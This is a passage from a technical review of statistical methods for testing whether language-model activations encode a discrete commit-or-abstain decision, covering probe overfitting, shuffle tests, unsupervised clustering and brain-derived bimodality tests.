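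Kumaran also pooled the predictions of five probes before computing the AUROC, which can lower it if the probes' scores are on different scales. The probes learned from standardised activations, in which every entry has the same spread. If the projections applied the same weights to the original activations, their direction was slightly different from the probe's. The scores within each class may also be far from normally distributed, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

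The check therefore suggests that the AUROC and the separation describe different sets of numbers, but it does not prove that the direction was overfitted. Computing the AUROC of the projected values would help, because a value near 1 would point to overfitting, while a value near 0.94 would mean that the normal curves fit the two classes badly.

### Projecting only held-out trials

The first remedy is to train the direction and test for two groups on different trials. In the simplest version, the researcher trains a probe on 1,000 trials and runs the dip test and the mixture comparison on the other 1,000. A gap caused by overfitting disappears in the second half because the probe wasn't fitted to those trials.

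Five-fold cross-validation uses the data more efficiently, but it produces five directions. Testing each fold separately is safer than pooling the raw scores, as is putting the scores on a common scale using only the mean and standard deviation of each probe's training data. With 2,000 trials, each fold contains 400, which is small enough for Greene and colleagues' test of whether two peaks suffice.

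Projecting held-out trials onto the probe's direction matters even when the signal is real. Suppose an activation contains a graded quantity, and the model abstains whenever that quantity exceeds a cut-off. With enough dimensions, a probe can use accidental differences in the other dimensions to separate even the training trials closest to the cut-off. The graded signal would then look like two states in the training trials but like a single smooth distribution in new ones.

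If the gap disappears in held-out trials, the probe may have missed a two-state signal. In *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) similarly argue that when a search has no labels, splitting the sample "exposes rather than repairs" the failure. In their model, adding dimensions of pure noise makes the right direction harder to find, even though the two groups remain just as recoverable in principle.

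They recommend searching in fewer dimensions. For a probe, that could mean reducing each activation before training to its coordinates along the 50 directions of greatest variance, chosen without using the labels. With 1,600 training trials, Montanari and Zhou's limit for noise would then be √(50/1,600), or about 0.18. The reduction can also discard the direction that separates the groups, since Grozavescu and Girolami warn that directions unrelated to the groups may have more variance.

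### Shuffling the labels

A shuffle test measures how much structure the whole procedure finds when the labels carry no information.

1. Assign the commit and abstain labels to the trials at random, keeping the number of each.
2. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels, with the same settings.
3. Project the trials as in the real analysis, and compute the dip, the separation and the BIC difference.
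4. Repeat many times. If *b* of *m* shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the analysis wrongly includes training trials, the shuffled labels will also produce two clear groups, and the real result will no longer stand out.

This comparison is better than one with simulated noise because it uses the real activations, including their correlations and any groups they already contain, such as possible clusters by answer digit. A shuffled direction can pick up some of that structure by accident, and the test accounts for this.

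Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including the topic and difficulty of the question. A significant result therefore shows that the labels are related to the groups, but not whether the groups correspond to different decisions or different kinds of question.

A shuffled-label control also can't distinguish a graded signal from two states, since a graded signal predicts the real labels better than shuffled ones. A useful addition is to train a probe on a label made by splitting a continuous quantity at a threshold. In Kumaran's data, the label could be whether the probability of the chosen option is above its median. If this probe's projections show a gap as wide as the decision probe's, then the decision probe's gap is poor evidence for a discrete decision.

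### Allowing for the choice of layer

Kumaran analysed the projections at the layer where the decision probe had the highest AUROC. The highest of many estimates tends to be too high. If 40 layers had the same true AUROC, and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest estimate would exceed the true value by about 0.02 on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar errors.

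Choosing among layers matters little for the dip test on Gemma. A cautious correction multiplies the p-value by the number of layers tried, so even with 100 layers, Gemma's p-value of less than one in a million would stay below one in ten thousand. But the correction could easily make a borderline result no longer significant, especially if the researcher picked the layer with the largest dip rather than the highest AUROC.

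A better correction is to choose the layer using some of the trials and run the tests on the rest. Another is to repeat the choice within the shuffle test, by training probes at every layer for each shuffle and picking the best layer again. Reporting the dip and the separation at every layer would also help, since a gap that appears at one layer but not at its neighbours would look like a result of how the layer was chosen.

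### Using a direction from another dataset

The hardest test of a direction is to apply it to a dataset of different questions. A direction learned from one dataset can't have been fitted to accidental features of individual trials in another, and any grouping it produces there is less likely to depend on the topics and wording of the first. If two groups appear in the second dataset and match the model's behaviour there, they are much better evidence of a discrete decision than two groups in the first.

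Kumaran's study contains a suitable second dataset. It also tested both Gemma models on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, but analyzed activations only for SimpleQA. Gemma 4 abstained on only 32 of the MMLU-Pro questions (6.4%), so a second peak would be hard to detect. Gemma 3 would be a better test because it committed to an answer on 85 (17%).

If the groups don't appear, the direction may have been overfitted, or the model may represent the same decision along a different direction for a different kind of question. Training a new probe on half of the second dataset and testing it on the other half would help distinguish between these explanations.

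An easier check uses a direction learned from a different label. Kumaran's steering vector for stated confidence, for example, didn't depend on the abstain labels. Projecting onto this vector the 1,800 trials that weren't used to compute it would show whether two groups appear along a direction that wasn't chosen to separate commit from abstain.

### Why probabilities pile up near 0 and 1

Even a fair direction can appear to give two groups if the researcher tests the probe's probabilities instead of its raw scores. Logistic regression turns a score *s* into a probability *q* with the logistic (or sigmoid) function, which gave a single bell curve two peaks in an earlier example. The function is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Raising a score from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 only moves it from 0.993 to 0.998. Very high scores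 therefore end up bunched together near a probability of 1, and very low scores near 0, even if the raw scores were far apart.

If scores follow a single bell curve with mean −5 and standard deviation 5, about 16% of them are above 0. This share is close to Gemma 4's abstention rate. The table divides the probabilities into five equal intervals.

| Probability | Corresponding scores | Share of trials |
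|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | below −1.39 | 76.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −1.39 to −0.41 | 5.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.41 to 0.41 | 3.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.41 to 1.39 | 3.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | above 1.39 | 10.1% |

A histogram of these probabilities has a large group near 0, a smaller one near 1 and few trials between them. The scores have only one peak, at −5, and their density falls steadily on either side.

An exact rule covers scores that follow a normal distribution centred on 0. If *f* is the density of the scores and σ their standard deviation, the density of the probabilities is *f*(*s*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)). Its logarithm has zero slope where

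*s*/σ² = 2*q* − 1.

The right side rises with *s* at a rate of at most 1/2. If σ² is 2 or less, the only solution is *s* = 0, and the probabilities have one peak, at 0.5. If σ² is greater than 2, there are three solutions, and the probabilities have two peaks with a valley at 0.5. So when a probe's scores follow a single bell curve centred on 0, its probabilities have two peaks if the standard deviation of the scores is above about 1.41.

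Kumaran's mixture fit for Gemma 3 avoided this problem because it didn't use probabilities (its component means, −2.67 and 1.31, are outside the range from 0 to 1). The analysis of variance did use them. Linear rescaling doesn't change its measure, partial η², but other rescalings that preserve order can, contrary to the paper's defense of the measure. For example, suppose two commit trials score −4 and −2 and two abstain trials score 2 and 4. The decision explains 90% of the variance in the scores and 99% in the corresponding probabilities, while AUROC is 1 for both.

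Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the raw scores, which they can recover from each saved probability *q* as ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). They could do the missing held-out check without running the model again by converting Kumaran's saved held-out probabilities to scores and repeating the tests within each fold.

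## Looking for clusters without labels

Kumaran found the two groups in Gemma along a direction trained on commit and abstain labels. Other methods look for groups in activations without using any record of what the model did, so they can't fit a direction to the behaviour. However, the groups they find may be unrelated to the behaviour, because activations often cluster by topic, text format or answer letter.

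### Searching for a direction with two groups

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether a model represents a statement as true, without relying on the model's output. They used contrast pairs, such as "Is 2+2=4? Yes" and "Is 2+2=4? No". They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. For each question, the difference between the two results is a vector *c*, and these vectors average zero across questions.

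Bimodal salience search, a method in the paper's appendix, looks for a direction θ along which these vectors form two tight groups, one on each side of zero. It minimises the loss

*L*(θ) = ( var{θ·*c* below 0} + var{θ·*c* at or above 0} ) / var{all θ·*c*}.

The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it in small steps to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues used 20 random starts and kept the best result. They divide by the total variance because a network can stretch its activations along one direction without changing its behaviour if later layers undo the stretching. Their simpler alternative, which takes the direction of greatest variance, does not correct for this stretching.

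Across five models and ten datasets, the two groups matched the correct answers 70.2% of the time on average. Using the direction of greatest variance gave 70.1%, and logistic regression trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. The search doesn't show which group means "true", so its accuracy is calculated as if researchers could tell.

The loss is a poor guide to whether a distribution has two peaks, as its values for some simple shapes show.

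| Shape of the projections, centred on their average | Loss |
|---|---|
| All values at one of two points | 0 |
| Two equal normal groups, 3.06 standard deviations apart | 0.50 |
| One uniform distribution | 0.50 |
| One normal distribution | 0.73 |
| Two normal groups of equal width, with Gemma 4's weights and separation | 0.85 |

The last shape scores worse than a single bell curve because the method always splits the data at their average. When one group is much larger than the other, the average lies inside the larger group, and here the split puts almost a third of that group on the smaller group's side. The search would therefore rank a direction with a single bell curve above one with the shape that Kumaran reports for Gemma 4.

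### The most prominent feature

The main method in the same paper, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe that gives each member of a pair a probability of being true. If these are *q*⁺ for "Yes" and *q*⁻ for "No", the loss for the pair is

(*q*⁺ − (1 − *q*⁻))² + min(*q*⁺, *q*⁻)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when at least one of them is near zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this loss can't single out truth. If *q*⁺ is 1 when a question mentions an animal and 0 when it doesn't, and *q*⁻ is 1 − *q*⁺, then both terms are zero for every question. An animal detector therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, as does a detector for any other property a question either has or lacks.

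The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, prompts containing film reviews, each ending in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They applied three methods: CCS, k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages, and the direction of greatest variance. Without the added words, all three separated positive reviews from negative ones well. Adding the words reduced their accuracy on the reviews to 50%, the same as guessing. K-means and the direction of greatest variance separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

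In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review. The team chose that opinion at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion. In a plot of the activations, the largest split was now between her two opinions, and each half still contained smaller groups for the reviews themselves.

Farquhar and colleagues did not test bimodal salience search, but it rewards much the same kind of separation as k-means with two clusters, so their objection very likely applies to it too. In Gemma, the most prominent feature after the answer could easily be the digit the model has just given.

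Later work has tried to address this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most salient difference within each pair, the one between the "Yes" and "No" templates, and assumes that the next most salient difference is knowledge. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a consistency test. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, made a "Yes" and a "No" version of each, and ran CCS on all four versions in 16 models.

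The contradiction index multiplies the probabilities a probe gives the two "Yes" versions, multiplies those it gives the two "No" versions, and adds the two products. Suppose the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 for its "Yes" version and 0.08 for its "No" version, and gives the harmful statement 0.14 and 0.86. The index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If the probe instead gives the safe statement 0.85 and 0.15 and the harmful one 0.88 and 0.12, the index is about 0.77, because the probe rates both statements as true.

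In some pairs, the two statements differ only by the word "not", so a probe could separate them by detecting an extra word. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". Scores got worse in the models whose representations had been consistent, which suggests that the probes for those models weren't detecting just any extra word. They could still have been detecting "not" itself, though this is less of a risk in pairs whose statements are worded independently. None of these measures tests for discreteness, since a graded signal can be just as consistent as a two-state one.

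### Density peaks in hidden layers

Density-peak clustering doesn't require researchers to choose the number of clusters. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt for 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, then clustered the activations at each layer.

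1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally, from the distances between neighbouring activations.
2. Estimate the density around each activation from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour. A short distance means a crowded region.
3. Find the local peaks of the density and assign every activation to one of them.
4. Compare each peak with the saddle point, the highest point of the valley between it and a neighbouring peak. If a t-test finds that the difference in log density could be due to chance, merge the two.

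Doimo and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to compare the clusters with groupings by subject and by answer letter. The ARI measures how often two groupings agree, across all pairs of questions, on whether a pair belongs together, corrected for chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Subject, early layers, five examples in the prompt | Letter, late layers, examples in the prompt | Letter, late layers, after fine-tuning |
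|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |

Early layers grouped the questions by subject and late layers grouped them by answer letter, but both results depended on the conditions. Without examples in the prompt, the ARI for subject stayed below 0.27. The examples came from a set with only five per subject, so prompts on the same subject apparently contained the same five in different orders. Some of the clustering by subject may reflect this repeated text.

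In the late layers of Llama 3 8B, activations formed clear clusters by answer letter only after fine-tuning, although the model answered about as accurately with five examples in the prompt. Doimo and colleagues explain that an activation only has to be on the right side of the boundary between two letters, so the model can choose correctly even when many activations lie close to the boundary and don't form separate clusters. The absence of clusters is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't encode the choice.

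They also caution that density estimates become unreliable above about 15 to 20 dimensions. The intrinsic dimensions they measured ranged from 4 to 22, with most layers below 16.

### Mixtures over reasoning steps

Researchers can also fit mixture models to activations with many dimensions instead of to a single projection. *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) did this for four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Another language model labelled each step as setup, computation, verification or final answer. Chang and colleagues recorded every layer's activation at the first token of each step, reduced it to 128 numbers, and fitted a separate Gaussian mixture to each type of step. They call the mixture components "regimes" and interpret them as patterns of internal computation.

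When Bespoke-Stratos-7B worked on graduate-level science questions, the average probability of one regime in the final layer of verification steps was about 0.24 higher in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. The mixture was fitted without correctness labels, so correctness is an independent outcome here. But this is one of 168 differences for that type of step (28 layers times six regimes), and the correct and incorrect steps come largely from different questions. Across all models and datasets, incorrect attempts also averaged 265 steps, compared with 149 for correct ones, so a few long failures could dominate an average over steps.

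The method can't show that there is only one regime. Chang and colleagues chose the number of components with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is undefined for a single cluster because there is no other cluster to compare it with. BIC can compare one component with several. Each mixture also pools activations from all layers, so its components may partly correspond to early, middle and late layers. Chang and colleagues subtracted each layer's overall average, but this doesn't remove layer differences that are specific to one type of step.

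*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows how much the number of clusters can matter. It re-examines a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. Every clustering method it tried on the responses' embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) selected more than two clusters. When a language model sorted 750 of the responses by content instead, one metaphor dominated and the remaining responses were spread over many others.

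### The mixture index and gaps in the inputs

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need at least two dimensions. One of their measures is the mixture index, which for a feature with coordinates *f* is

*M* = max over *v* and *c* of P( |*v*·*f* + *c*| < ε √E[(*v*·*f* + *c*)²] ).

For a two-dimensional feature, this means drawing a straight line so that as many points as possible lie close to it. With ε = 0.1, "close" means within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. The index is the share of points that are this close. A high value suggests that the supposed feature is really several features, with one at zero whenever another is active.

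The index does not test for two groups, despite its name. In one dimension, a single normal distribution scores about 8%, and a mixture of two equally wide normal distributions with Gemma 4's mixing weights and separation scores about 11%.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidate features using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of vectors. They ranked 1,000 groups of dictionary entries from GPT-2 by a score that is higher when the mixture index is low and the dimensions depend on each other. The group for days of the week ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Activations for the seven days form separate clusters around a circle, but their mixture index is low because no straight line passes close to many of the clusters.

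These clusters also show how gaps in the inputs can produce gaps in the activations. No day name falls between Monday and Tuesday. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activations moved towards Tuesday. The model could represent intermediate times, but the day names alone didn't include any.

### Dip tests along many projections

Researchers can also search for clusters by applying the dip test repeatedly. Greene and colleagues developed their extension of the test for a clustering algorithm called SCAMP, which tests each coordinate of the data, splits the data wherever a coordinate has more than one peak, and repeats the process in each part. It stops splitting a part when no coordinate has a significant second peak or too few points remain. SCAMP can miss clusters that are separated only along a combination of coordinates. Greene and colleagues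 suggest finding these by first converting the data to coordinates along the directions of greatest variance.

Random directions are a poor alternative. Suppose two groups are 6 standard deviations apart along one direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and each group has the same spread in every direction. Along a random direction, the typical separation is only 6/√1,000, or about 0.19 standard deviations, so the two groups merge into one peak. *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) combines random projections with distances from a reference point, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the data. Two groups that are far apart can have different typical distances from that point even when no single coordinate separates them.

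Another option is to hold the input fixed and look for groups. *De-Diffusing WAMs* (2026) studies a robot-control system in which one model predicts future video and another converts the prediction into actions. The predictions depend on random noise, so the researchers could generate many of them for the same situation and check whether they formed separate groups. Any groups could not have come from differences between inputs. This check isn't possible with Kumaran's data, since each prompt always gives the same activation.

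### Comparing clusters with a null model

Many clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data have none. One safeguard is to compare the results with those from a null model, which generates artificial data that share some properties of the real data but contain no clusters. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) generates normally distributed data with the same covariance as the real data and runs the whole search for directions on each artificial dataset. A direction in the real data has to be stronger than those found in the artificial data, and a dip test then checks whether the data projected onto it have more than one peak.

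For one direction, the dip test gave a p-value of 0.234, while Silverman's test gave a p-value below 0.002. The paper attributes the disagreement to the dip test being weak at detecting groups of unequal size, and recommends Silverman's test for asymmetric projections. But Silverman's test can also give a low p-value when a single group has a long tail, and choosing a test after seeing the projection's shape makes false positives more likely.

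Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, looked for clusters in static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, and left context-dependent vectors to future work. Quigley used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as noise. It put only about 5% of 20,000 words into clusters in each of two widely used sets of embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec. Most of these clusters reflected text formats, such as decimal numbers, news boilerplate and lists of athletes, and none consisted of colours, animals or emotions.

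Quigley also trained embeddings on Wikipedia text, and again on copies with the words shuffled. The ordinary text produced clusters, but after shuffling, HDBSCAN labelled every word as noise. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs, so at these settings the clusters depended on which words occur together. The GloVe clusters also depended on the minimum cluster size, and disappeared when Quigley raised it from 50 to 100.

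Showing that data differ from a normal distribution doesn't reveal what caused the difference. In one type of embedding, neighbouring words shared more of their other neighbours than in normal data with the same covariance. Quigley found that embeddings trained on shuffled text had an excess 91% as large, but with a different pattern, in which a few words were neighbours of very many others. The size of the excess therefore couldn't show that it came from how words are used together.

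### Which cluster is the decision?

If a search of Gemma's activations finds several clusters that pass these comparisons, researchers could use the following method to check whether any correspond to committing or abstaining.

1. Find the clusters using half of the questions, without looking at the model's later decisions.
2. Fix the boundaries between clusters and assign the other half of the questions to them.
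3. Compare the abstention rates of the clusters in this second half.
4. Repeat the comparison among questions with the same topic and the same answer digit.
5. Shuffle the commit and abstain labels within each of these sets many times, to see how large a difference chance would produce.

The percentage of questions on which clusters and decisions agree can be misleadingly high when the groups differ in size. Two clusters with Gemma 4's mixture weights would agree with its decisions on about 74% of questions even if they were unrelated to those decisions. The ARI corrects for this chance agreement.

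Searching through many clusters also produces accidental matches. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested 200 clusters of tokens for links to attributes of words. Six appeared related to whether words were taboo, but two of those contained only one token with a taboo rating. Setting a minimum cluster size and correcting for the number of clusters would reduce such errors.

Researchers should compare each clustering with other labels that might explain it, as well as with the decision. If a clustering has an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.8 with the answer digit and 0.1 with the decision, it mainly reflects the digit, even if its agreement with the decision is statistically significant.

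Clusters should also lead to different behaviour. *De-Diffusing WAMs* used k-means to divide the video predictions for each situation into two groups, then compared the average actions that followed each group. K-means had not used the actions, so they were an independent test. In one of the two simulated benchmarks, differences between predictions for the same situation accounted for only 0.03% of the total variance in actions, so even clearly separate groups of predictions would have had little effect on what the robot did.

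## Pooled questions that imitate two states

Even if the two groups in Gemma's activations pass every check on the direction and the clustering, they may reflect two kinds of question rather than two states of the model. Premise 6 of the argument about Gemma rules this out, but Kumaran's data can't be used to test that premise because Gemma read each question only once. Neuroscientists who look for two states in the brain can repeat one stimulus many times. Recent attempts to apply their tests to language models show how important this repetition is.

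### One input, one activation

A language model with fixed weights computes its activations deterministically from its input. Running it twice on the same text gives the same activation at every layer and position, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Chatbots vary their answers because the software that runs the model usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities the model computed. This happens after the model has computed the activations that produced those probabilities, and it affects later activations only by changing the model's next input.

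If Kumaran had asked Gemma 4 the same question a hundred times with random sampling, the activation after the answer could have taken at most four values, one for each digit the model might have chosen. Kumaran's histogram of 2,000 projections therefore shows only how 2,000 prompts differ from each other.

Brain responses vary even when the stimulus stays the same. According to *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, brain activity just before a stimulus influences whether a person consciously sees it. Small differences in this starting state don't change the course of the response, but large ones can switch it to one associated with unconscious processing. Repeating a stimulus can therefore reveal two states in a brain, but not in a frozen network.

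Kumaran controlled for one difference between questions, their difficulty, when analysing stated confidence but not when analysing the projections. Kumaran measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered a question correctly in 20 attempts with the options shuffled, though a question that is hard for GPT-4o may not be hard for Gemma. Stated confidence retained a share of its predictive power under the other controls, and adding difficulty changed that share by less than two percentage points.

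### Graded items with different thresholds

Two groups can appear even when every item responds in a graded way and the items differ only by degrees. Consider a toy network that receives clues about an unnamed object. Its activation rises from 0 to 10 as the number of clues *k* increases:

activation = 10 / (1 + *e*^(−κ(*k* − *t*))).

The threshold *t* is the number of clues at which the activation reaches 5, and κ is the steepness of the rise. With κ = 1, an item's activation rises gradually, taking about 4.4 more clues to go from 1 to 9. The table shows eight items with evenly spaced thresholds.

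| Threshold | 2 clues | 3 clues | 4 clues | 5 clues | 6 clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| 4.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Each row rises smoothly, but in the column for four clues, three items are above 8, three are below 2, and only two are in between. The curve is flat at both ends, so items well past their thresholds cluster near 10 and items well short of them near 0.

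A rule from an earlier calculation shows when this produces two peaks. Suppose the thresholds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and every item gets a number of clues equal to the average threshold. Then κ(*k* − *t*) follows a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation κτ. The activation is this quantity passed through the logistic function, just as a probe's probability is its score passed through the same function. The pooled activations therefore have two peaks whenever

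κτ > √2 ≈ 1.41.

With κ = 1, a threshold spread of one clue gives a single peak at 5, while a spread of two clues gives two peaks, near 0.2 and 9.8. Adding more items would only make the two peaks easier to see.

Kumaran's questions may differ in a similar way. Some of the facts probably appeared often in Gemma's training data and others hardly at all, and Gemma may need more evidence to commit on some topics than on others. With one reading per question, a researcher sees only one cell in each row of such a table and can't tell what the other cells would contain.

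### Repeated sounds near the hearing threshold

The test researchers have tried to transfer comes from the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes and a limited-capacity network, the workspace, that shares selected information among them. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters the workspace, and entry is all-or-none. A stimulus near the limit of perception should therefore produce a strong, lasting response on some trials and almost none on others.

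*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction on 20 listeners. They heard two French vowels at five loudness levels in continuous noise. Some trials contained only noise. Each listener heard each vowel 80 times at each level, while 64 scalp electrodes recorded brain activity. In one session, the listeners identified the vowel and rated how well they had heard it. In another, they heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks.

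For each moment after the sound, Sergent and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish the loudest vowels from noise alone. They then projected every trial, including those at intermediate sound levels, onto the resulting direction. Their method resembles Kumaran's, but their labels described the sound rather than the listener's response. They also did not use the quieter vowels to choose the direction, so the classifier could not have forced those vowels into two groups.

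They compared three models of these projections. In the null model, loudness has no effect. In the graded model, the projections at each level follow one normal distribution, whose mean rises with loudness along an S-shaped curve. In the two-state model, they follow the mixture

*f*(*x*) = (1 − β) *N*(*x*; μ₀, σ) + β *N*(*x*; μ₁, σ),

where μ₀ is the mean for noise alone, μ₁ is the mean of the high state, and the share β of trials in the high state rises with loudness.

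The average response can't separate the graded model from the two-state model, since it can follow the same S-shaped curve in both. The spread across trials is more informative. In the two-state model, the variance is

σ² + β(1 − β)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

The second term is largest when β is one half. If σ is 1 and the two states are 3 apart, the standard deviation is 1.8 when half of the trials are in the high state, but 1.2 when 5% or 95% are. In the graded model, the standard deviation is a linear function of the mean, so it can't peak at a middle level.

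Sergent and colleagues found such a peak near the hearing threshold, starting 200 to 250 milliseconds after the sound. Between about 250 and 700 milliseconds, their comparison mostly favoured the two-state model. They also used the fitted model to estimate which state each trial was in. These estimates predicted, with an AUROC above 0.75, whether the listener reported hearing the vowel, although the model was fitted without those reports.

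Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, reran the comparison on the same recordings and found the same broad sequence, but the effect was small. Between 435 and 495 milliseconds, the two-state model predicted held-out trials better in only 12 to 14 of the 20 listeners, by an average of 0.0025 to 0.003 nat per trial.

Even when the same stimulus is repeated, a graded response can look like two states. If the response arrives slightly earlier on some trials than on others, measurements at one fixed moment will vary more, and a two-state model may fit them better. Van Rooyen therefore let the timing and size of the response vary from trial to trial in both models. The two-state model was then ahead by 0.0046 nat per trial (95% interval −0.0003 to 0.0094). Van Rooyen doesn't use this comparison to decide between the models because it had failed some of its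 accuracy checks on simulated data.

### From repeated sounds to repeated runs

Sergent and colleagues suggested that their models might apply to "any type of stimulus, task or population". Five years later, Dehaene and Naccache, two leading proponents of the workspace theory, proposed a similar test for language models. Their paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), comments on a study of Anthropic's Claude by Gurnee and colleagues, which identified the J-space, a set of directions in the model's middle layers that correspond to words the model is ready to output.

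Dehaene and Naccache point out that the study hadn't fully shown all-or-none entry into the J-space. They suggest showing a model an image at different contrasts. If entry is all-or-none, activation in the J-space should switch on abruptly at some contrast, while activation in earlier layers should rise steadily. They think an even better test would be to show images exactly at that threshold and look for two peaks in the distribution of J-space activation across runs.

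The second proposal can't work as stated in a frozen model, because a thousand runs with the same image would all give the same activation. Researchers would have to supply the variation, for example by adding different random noise to the image on each run. Two peaks could then appear because some noise patterns hid the object and others left it visible. To attribute the peaks to the model, researchers would need to know how much evidence each noisy image contained.

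Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment in which they blended two inputs. Van Rooyen raises a related objection to pooling the results, because different prompts switch at different blends.

### Counting clues about an unnamed concept

Van Rooyen designed a version of the brain test for Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model. Each text contains eight short clauses, of which 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 are clues that describe a target concept without naming it. The rest describe other concepts. For a penguin, one clue might be that it swims but can't fly. A probe trained to distinguish texts with eight clues from texts with none gives one number per text.

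The network adds no variation of its own, so van Rooyen varies the texts. Each combination of concept and clue count has 24 versions, which differ in their wording, the choice and position of the clues, and the other clauses. This gives 168 texts per concept. The simulated studies used 64 concepts, or 10,752 texts in all.

Several texts per concept can distinguish two explanations for a pooled histogram in which half the projections at a given clue count are high and half are low. If each concept has its own threshold and little else varies, all 24 texts about a concept will usually fall on the same side. If the model instead enters a high state on half of the texts about every concept, each concept's texts will split roughly evenly, and the chance that all 24 fall on the same side is 2 × 0.5²⁴, or about one in eight million.

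The statistical comparison makes use of this difference. It measures how well each model predicts new concepts, using five-fold cross-validation with whole concepts held out. The threshold of a held-out concept is unknown, so a model with varying thresholds gives the concept's *n* projections the likelihood

*q* = ∫ *p*(*y*₁ | *k*₁, *t*) × … × *p*(*yₙ* | *kₙ*, *t*) *p*(*t*) d*t*,

where *yᵢ* is the projection for text *i* and *kᵢ* its number of clues. The formula averages over possible thresholds *t*, but within each possibility it applies one threshold to every text about the concept. The score for the concept is

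Δ = (ln *q*₂ − ln *q*₁) / *n*,

where *q*₂ comes from a two-state model and *q*₁ from a graded one. A positive score favours two states.

Van Rooyen used four graded models and four two-state models, including one of each from the brain study. The other three graded models let the threshold vary by concept, let the spread vary by concept, or added skew. In each round, the procedure chose the best model of each type using only the training concepts.

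Resampling the concepts then gave a 95% interval for the average score. The result was two states if the whole interval was above zero, a graded response if the whole interval was below zero, and inconclusive otherwise.

### How often each test was wrong

Before applying the procedure to real activations, van Rooyen measured its error rates on simulated projections. Van Rooyen calls this kind of check a transfer audit, which measures how often a test gives the wrong answer when researchers apply it to a new kind of system.

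There were 12,000 graded datasets, 1,000 for each of twelve settings. Some settings gave the concepts different thresholds or spreads, and some skewed the distributions. Another 600 datasets came from two-state models, 50 for each of twelve settings. Van Rooyen also ran the two standard tests that Kumaran had used, the dip test and a comparison of normal mixtures by BIC, on projections for two, three and four clues. The BIC comparison counted as finding two components if the two-component mixture scored better by more than 10 points at any of these clue counts.

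| Test | Graded datasets reported as two-state, of 12,000 | Two-state datasets detected, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 0 | 18 |
| Normal mixtures compared by BIC | 5,577 | 412 |
| The brain study's two models | 989 | not reported |
| Van Rooyen's audited procedure | 0 | 599 |

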